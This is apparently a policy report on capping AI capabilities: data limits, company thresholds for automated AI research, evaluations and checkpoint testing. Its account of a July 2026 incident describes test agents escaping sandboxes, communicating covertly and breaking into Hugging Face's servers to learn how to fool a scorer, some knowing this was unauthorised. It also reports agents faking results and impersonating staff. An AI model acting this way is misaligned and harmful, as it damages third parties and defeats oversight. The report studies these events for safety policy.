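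Rathi and Radford suggest a narrower filter that would remove texts about how developers test and monitor AI systems. A model with bad goals would then know less about evading tests and monitoring, which might make it less dangerous. Rathi and Radford have not tried this filter, and it would leave the model's research ability intact.

### A limit on the amount of data

If developers cannot separate the dangerous material from the rest, a regulator could instead limit the total amount of data they train on. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), five participants named data as a possible constraint on AI progress, and one said that it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". A rule limiting data is difficult to write, because the amount depends on how one counts it.

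Whether the filtered Deep Ignorance models trained on less data than the unfiltered ones depends on how the data is counted. Filtering left the team with less text, so it repeated some to reach the same 550 billion tokens. Both sets of models therefore processed the same number of tokens, but the filtered models used less distinct text. A rule based on distinct text would have to define what counts as a copy, and a developer could complicate that by having a language model rewrite each document ten times. Counts also aren't comparable across kinds of data. Evo 2's 9 trillion base pairs are 16 times the Deep Ignorance token count, but a model trained only on DNA cannot hold a conversation.

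The quality of the training text matters as well as its volume. Rathi and Radford trained on web pages selected for educational value, because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests when trained on a general selection. Under a volume limit, developers would keep their best text, so ability would fall much less than volume. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the broad link between the size and diversity of a dataset and a model's performance is well established, but it is uncertain how particular features of the data produce new abilities. A regulator would therefore have little basis for choosing the limit.

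Models can also produce new data. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic text, but anyone setting a limit on the volume of training data would have to decide whether the text itself counts, and whether a model's own attempts at a problem count when it learns from them through reinforcement learning.

A limit on the amount of training data would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute. At about four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens in the background section's example take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. An inspector with enough access to count the tokens during training could also count the operations. A limit on D alone would also let a developer keep enlarging the model, while a compute limit, based on 6 × N × D, covers both model size and data.

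## Company thresholds for AI that automates AI research

Developers have no good way to prevent a model from becoming skilled at AI research, so anyone who wants to limit that skill has to measure it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety policy that sets a capability threshold for this skill. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

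AI research automation is the leading candidate for a capability ceiling because it could lead to the other dangerous capabilities. AI systems that do the work of AI developers could build better systems, which would then build even better ones, a loop known as *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that automated AI research alone could make every other threat on its list "develop very quickly". A model's skill with pathogens might then go from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

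### Three definitions

The Anthropic policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the basis of its approach. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps critical levels for machine-learning research, but the definitions in the table come from version 3.0, published seven months earlier.

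| Company | Level | Definition | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Pursue security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment, publish reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | High | Every OpenAI researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Meet a high standard of security |
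| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Models have sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Tighten security, and make a case for safety before wide use, including inside the company |
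| Google DeepMind | Automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stricter security |

Only OpenAI's Critical level is close to a ceiling. The other thresholds trigger requirements for safeguards, although a company could find that it lacks the safeguards it needs to continue.

Anthropic's definition is the most precise. Its baseline is the fastest progress the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one would then mean a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in that year, which would take three years at the usual rate.

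Researchers would have to work much more than three times as fast to achieve this, because they also need compute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much labour at first, and perhaps ten times as much after several months, once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

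OpenAI's Critical level is higher, and a model can meet its definition in either of two ways. One is to speed up progress so that a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and to sustain that pace for "several months". This condition can be met only after the speed-up has happened. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would already have built three generations of models, or about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The other way is to be a superhuman research scientist, which could apply sooner. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that current models are already superhuman at narrow tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such models from a superhuman research scientist.

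### Promises to stop

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment of its models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed the company to deploy or store a model above a threshold only with the required safeguards.

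Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional promise. It now separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will take the lead. One of the recommendations is that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe.

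Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model above the research threshold. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

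The new policy changed the threshold as well as the promise. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling out that level of capability had become "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy, two weeks later, dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a version of the higher one, which applied when AI compressed two years of progress into one.

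Some readers took this to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, a much harder condition to meet. In Cotra's simple model, doubling productivity speeds up improvement in methods by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If better methods account for half of all progress, overall progress speeds up by only about 21 percent.

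In July, Anthropic ruled out another reading, under which AI tools could meet the threshold just by offsetting a slowdown. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace as ideas became harder to find, and AI tools brought it back to normal, the tools would be responsible for half of the progress, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a fair reason for a trigger to exclude this case, but a ceiling defined the same way would let a company depend heavily on automated research, and progress could then jump if the cause of the slowdown went away.

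OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the 2025 version drops the "low" and "medium" levels. The new version still requires a halt for Critical self-improvement. It also lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

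Google DeepMind has had fewer commitments to weaken. When it published its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended that the whole field adopt, at a minimum, especially strong security for models that can do machine-learning research. Version 3.1 of the framework puts research automation and misalignment in one risk area. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this version as an improvement overall but says it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

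Anthropic and OpenAI both now give competition as a reason for exceptions. A company that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to stop alone, so a voluntary threshold makes a poor ceiling. The companies' definitions could still be useful in a law or treaty that bound everyone.

### Tests that run out

Companies usually start assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold by giving it tasks from software engineering and AI research. METR summarises such results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier and about four hours to train an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it.

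These tests stop being informative when models can do nearly all the tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could not give a precise time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

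A saturated test cannot show that a model is below a threshold. Developers can write harder tasks, but a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to write and to test on people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

### TasteVal and the comparison with experts

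A test can stay useful for longer if it has no maximum score and compares models with people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes this approach to one part of a researcher's skill, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. In each, the model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

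Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They measured how much experimental compute a model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small.

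Frontier models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Measured by final score instead, progress has not accelerated, and its doubling time has stayed at 14.6 months.

Both trends can be correct. Scores in research tasks often rise more slowly the longer a run goes on. Suppose doubling the compute near the end of a run adds only two points. A model that scores two points higher throughout the run can then reach the same score with half the compute. A small, steady improvement in scores can therefore appear as a rapid improvement in efficiency. The efficiency figure matters more for forecasting how fast a company with limited compute can advance, but a regulator could give very different impressions depending on which figure it reported.

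Opus 5.5's result does not put it over Anthropic's threshold. In Cotra's model, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would speed up improvement in methods by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5. If better methods account for half of progress, overall progress would be about 26 percent faster, well short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Doubling progress through more efficient experiments alone would take a ninefold efficiency gain. Models would go from a 2.3-fold gain to a ninefold one in about six months if the gain doubled every three months, or in more than two years at the older rate.

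TasteVal leaves out much of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the models did not have to decide what was worth studying. The fixed coding agent isolates the skill they wanted to measure, but it excludes what a company gains from Opus 5.5's programming and from running many copies at once. But a whole project could also fail for reasons that never arise in a short task with a clear score. The experiments are also small. Forty hours on an H100 at half its rated speed is about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, and frontier training runs use millions of times more. Skill at this scale may not carry over to decisions about the largest runs.

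Experiments this small would also be possible under the MIRI draft, which would let anyone run 16 chips without declaring them. Those chips could complete the computing for one TasteVal run in two and a half hours.

### Asking staff and timing progress

When models score near the top of existing tests, companies ask their own researchers how much AI helps them. In an Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) discussed in the forum thread *wunan's shortform*, heavy users reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of over threefold. According to Cotra, by late 2026 Anthropic staff informally estimated the effect of internal models at about twelvefold.

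People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are far better, so users may well be right that they work faster, but they could still greatly overestimate the gain. Staff may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 relied partly on such a survey, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

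A company can also measure the result directly, by tracking how fast its models' scores rise on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. This method doesn't require an estimate of researchers' productivity, but it does need a baseline, enough models to fit a trend, and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and compute. It also works best inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear when the internal models are included.

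At Anthropic, staff experts draft an assessment, others in the company criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic decided that it had not crossed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products, and that the company's research was significantly faster but "not yet twice as fast". Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated, so they could no longer measure further gains. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company kept its rating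 of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. The report also covered an internal system called Model 2, which was apparently stronger than any model Anthropic had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it but was not slowing development in general.

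Estimates of the pace then rose quickly. Mowshowitz cites estimates of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the Opus 5.5 system card, from late September, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. Including more recent internal models raised this to about 1.9. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace since October 2025 was roughly twice that of the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

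METR also revisited the August decision in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

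Anthropic's second decision came within a week. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it stated in an amended prospectus that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two documents do not contradict each other, because the system card is about a single model, while the prospectus is based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

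The November decision complicates the usual objection that capability thresholds apply too late. Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so the company can declare the threshold crossed before it has built the models responsible. But a regulator who wanted to use this threshold as a ceiling would have to decide what to forbid, because no released model had crossed it and the acceleration came from a combination of models, staff and compute. The regulator could ban the next large training run or limit how much AI the company used in its research, neither of which Anthropic's policy requires.

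The main consequence is that a Risk Report must now go to an outside reviewer if it covers a model above the threshold and omits important information. Anthropic had also made progress on some of its planned safeguards. It had started its security research projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons filters, three months ahead of schedule.

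### A line on a sliding scale

AI takes over research gradually, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. If AI instantly did 90 percent of a research team's work and people did the rest at their usual speed, the team would work ten times as fast. That is about the increase in labour that Cotra thinks is needed to double AI progress, yet the company still could not replace its researchers. A ceiling that applied only to full automation would take effect after much of the acceleration had happened. This is why Anthropic has a second condition, the doubling of progress.

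But the doubling is hard to measure accurately. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest acceleration and one well above the twofold threshold. That is too wide for a ceiling, because a regulator who waits for the low estimate to pass 2 may act too late, while acting as soon as the high estimate reaches 2 may halt a company whose research is only slightly faster than before.

One remedy is to add lower thresholds that are easier to measure. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may make sense to add thresholds that are "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure", with lighter requirements. A ceiling could work the same way, requiring a company to report when it reaches 1.3 times the baseline pace, get outside approval for new training runs at 1.5 times, and halt at 2 times. This leaves a margin for error, though it does not make the measurement more accurate. The margin has to be wide because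 the published estimates for Anthropic rose from 1.5 to about 2 in roughly six weeks, although part of that rise came from better data.

### Outside evaluators

The developer both measures its model's capabilities and decides what the results mean, and it stands to lose revenue if it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold. For example, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological, cyber and other dangers, but none tested it for self-improvement. The article proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold, using criteria that OpenAI fixes beforehand. OpenAI's thresholds have been unclear in other areas too. After one of its models escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted outside experts who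 could not see why this did not count as Critical.

Outside evaluation depends on what the company lets evaluators see and publish. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied. A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The November assessment had by far the best access.

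| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus METR's own tests over ten working days | Could review and edit it, and METR approved the result |
| Misalignment section of the Risk Report, October | The internal report | Could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
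| Research acceleration, November | Internal data on training, compute and benchmark scores, and interviews with staff | Could redact confidential information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR was able to publish its overall conclusions in November, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. This is a conflict for a threshold on AI research, because the best evidence that a method speeds up research may also help a competitor copy it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though they have better reason to trust it than Anthropic's alone, since METR's conclusion was less convenient than the August report's.

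Amodei proposes a stronger arrangement, a law requiring companies to host embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. A permanent evaluator could track the pace of research month by month without waiting for the company to publish a report. But Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, and evaluators have no power to stop a company they find has crossed the threshold. A treaty would also need evaluators whom rival states trust, and few governments would let foreign inspectors read their companies' most valuable research data.

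### Uneven abilities

AI systems proved famous open theorems in 2026, but their abilities are uneven, even within AI research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong and consistent views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those views 60 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for random guessing.

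TASTE and TasteVal measure different skills. In TasteVal, a model tries to raise a score and finds out after each experiment whether it succeeded. In TASTE, it judges whether an idea is worth pursuing, and its answer can be checked only against people's opinions. Developers can more easily train models on work with feedback like TasteVal's, which includes much of the research that makes AI more capable. Baig and colleagues point out that important parts of safety research instead require the kind of judgment TASTE tests. Automation may therefore speed up the development of stronger AI before it does as much for safety, which weakens the case for waiting until human-level systems can help with safety research.

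AI abilities develop unevenly and become dangerous at different times, which is another reason to prefer separate thresholds for named hazards to a single one at "human level". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High. Anthropic, meanwhile, judged its models below its threshold for designing new biological weapons. With separate thresholds, a regulator could restrict a model's hacking without deciding whether the model was as intelligent as a person.

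A company that defines its threshold by a specific hazard can still change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. In May 2026, the company changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web points out that in its August report, Anthropic found that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition. Anthropic says the revision tracks the real danger better. That may be right, since many sources of help do not make a weapon feasible, but the new threshold is also higher.

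A list of hazards can also be incomplete, and a rule made up only of named thresholds would permit a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it began to study whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards or resist being shut down, none of which had its own category in the first version. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation a few months later, so the two companies disagree about whether AI that is very good at changing people's minds belongs on the list.

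A limit on research automation gives some protection against dangerous abilities that nobody has identified, because it slows their arrival. It does not address hazards in existing models. A compute cap can also delay unforeseen abilities, because it doesn't require listing them in advance.

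## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the problem of testing after training

A developer can test a model against a capability threshold only after training it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship OpenAI was launching at the time, and Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of the two models worked as agents, which can run code and use tools, inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to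 exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products.

Some of the tasks may be impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Stuck agents found flaws in a shared service for installing software and used them to exchange messages and reach the internet.

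Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had entered four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

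Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. By then, a week had passed since the break-in, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

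OpenAI had missed earlier signs, some of them during training.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | One team notices, but the leaders who handle the July incident do not know how significant it is |
| June 27 | A security tool detects network scanning, which staff trace to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
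| July 4–5 | Agents overload the software service, and staff find that someone has taken control of it | Takes the service offline, fixes the known flaws, resumes tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| July 19–20 | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | Stops the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face |
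| July 29 | Staff find another version of the research model still in use | Shuts it down |

### What remains disputed

OpenAI first described the incident as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reached a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 agent transcripts. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the automated scorer to detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its August account, OpenAI still lists the search for solutions as a main cause but agrees that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. The break-in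 therefore did not raise the agents' scores.

It is also unclear how far the agents recognised that they were breaking rules. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they may not have considered the work cheating. In reasoning logs that OpenAI published a month later, however, some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood examined only July 7 to July 13. For the weeks of training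 before that, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account, which omits the prompt it gave the agents.

### The interval before a test result

If a law had prohibited any model able to break into well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI could have learned that its research model was illegal only by building it and testing it. A test at the end of training would have been late, because agents first reached the internet during a training run on May 26, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

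OpenAI had a capability threshold for hacking, but it did not stop development. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day after the agents got back onto the internet, rates Sol as High for cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards but permits further development.

Testing creates some of the danger. A weak test can understate a model's ability, so testers have good reason to remove restrictions and give the model plenty of time. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time for reasoning than its customers can buy, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the message board. Testers have to turn off some safeguards, since they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But OpenAI was also not running its existing programs that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to misbehaviour, which would not have affected the measurement.

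Similar accidents have since happened at other organisations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, and did not reach any private data.

Someone could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It had reported all versions shut down by July 23, but found another six days later. If a developer can lose track of a version of its model during an emergency, a regulator would have trouble confirming that a company had secured every copy of a forbidden model.

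A company can also use a model internally before anyone has decided whether it is safe, or after deciding that it is too dangerous to sell. The research model in the July incident was for internal use only, so a rule that applied at release would not have covered it. The EU's AI Act might not have covered it for the same reason.

### Models too dangerous to release

The gap between internal and public models seems to have widened since then. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the companies had found these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely.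 Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results to show how large the gap is. But its main claim is plausible. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic had said in August that it did not plan to release its Model 2.

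One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only limited access to them. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would leave the models where they could do the most to automate AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also mentioned delaying the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the stronger models exist.

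A ceiling that applied only to released models would therefore miss the systems that worry these employees most. If it applied to all models, a company would have to give up a model it had already paid to train. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million hours on H100 chips running at half their rated speed, or roughly $110 million if an hour costs $2. An input limit blocks that run before it starts. When a model fails a capability test after training, the company already has a finished model, competitors who may soon have a similar one, and investors who expect a return.

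Anthropic and OpenAI already face that pressure. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither company wants to slow down alone. In September both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for a slower pace. Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

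After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the pause a positive sign and argues that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. But OpenAI chose the length of its pause and the conditions for ending it.

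### Checkpoints and safety margins

One way to shorten the dangerous interval is to test *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from different points in its training, and to stop training if one comes close to the threshold. The July case suggests that such tests could find warning signs. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply, but OpenAI measured these trends only afterwards.

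Checkpoint tests work when an ability grows gradually, but the developer has to stop below the threshold, because the model keeps improving between tests. With k* again as the highest permitted score, a simple rule is to stop once the measured score reaches

k_stop = k* − r × (T + L) − e

where r is how fast the score rises, T is the time between tests, L is how long a test takes, and e is how far the test might understate the model's ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k* is 60 points, the score rises by 2 points a week, tests start every two weeks and take one week, and they may miss 5 points of ability. Training should then stop at

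60 − 2 × (2 + 1) − 5 = 49

If the developer pauses training during each test, L drops out and the line moves up to 51.

The margin covers ordinary growth and known measurement error. People lose the useful abilities that a model would gain between 49 and 60, and the margin fails if the score jumps by more than 11 points between tests. The margin also has to allow for what developers can add later. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may look harmless because nobody has yet taught it to use its knowledge, so testers would have to give it some post-training before trusting the result. Each checkpoint is also a working model that can escape or be stolen.

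An ability can also jump without further training. METR and Redwood told Forlini that within hours of finding one another on the message board, the agents had a way to produce the answer to any task. Some 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their weights had not changed, but they could now pool their discoveries and computing time. A test of a single agent would have missed this, and so would tests scheduled by training progress. Testers could get a better estimate by letting large groups of agents work together for a long time, but that would recreate the conditions of the accident.

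Another kind of margin restricts a model unless its developer can show that it is below the threshold. In August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development of Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model was above the threshold. This is a sensible response to uncertain tests. But as tests saturate, developers will be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in almost any new model, and a ceiling with this standard of proof would stop nearly all of them.

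### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer could forecast whether a model will be dangerous before training it. It would train a series of smaller models with the same methods, measure how the hazardous ability grows, and extrapolate to the planned run. OpenAI now does something similar. It is holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it uses smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

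A forecast based on small models is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the large one. The research model and Sol were about the same size, yet the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. A forecast based on size alone would have been the same for both models. A forecast based on small models with the same post-training might have been more accurate if those models had also worked in large groups on impossible tasks.

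Sudden jumps are the main problem here too. If an ability is absent from every small model, there is no trend to extrapolate. Basic arithmetic, for example, was nearly absent from the smaller versions of GPT-3. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, regulators cannot count on a series of gradually worsening accidents to calibrate their forecasts.

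### Treating training as hazardous

Laboratories that study dangerous viruses seal the room before anyone is infected. A developer could likewise assume from the start of training that a model may be dangerous, and secure the work accordingly. These precautions address accidents directly and make theft harder. Unlike the other approaches, they do not depend on knowing when the model becomes dangerous.

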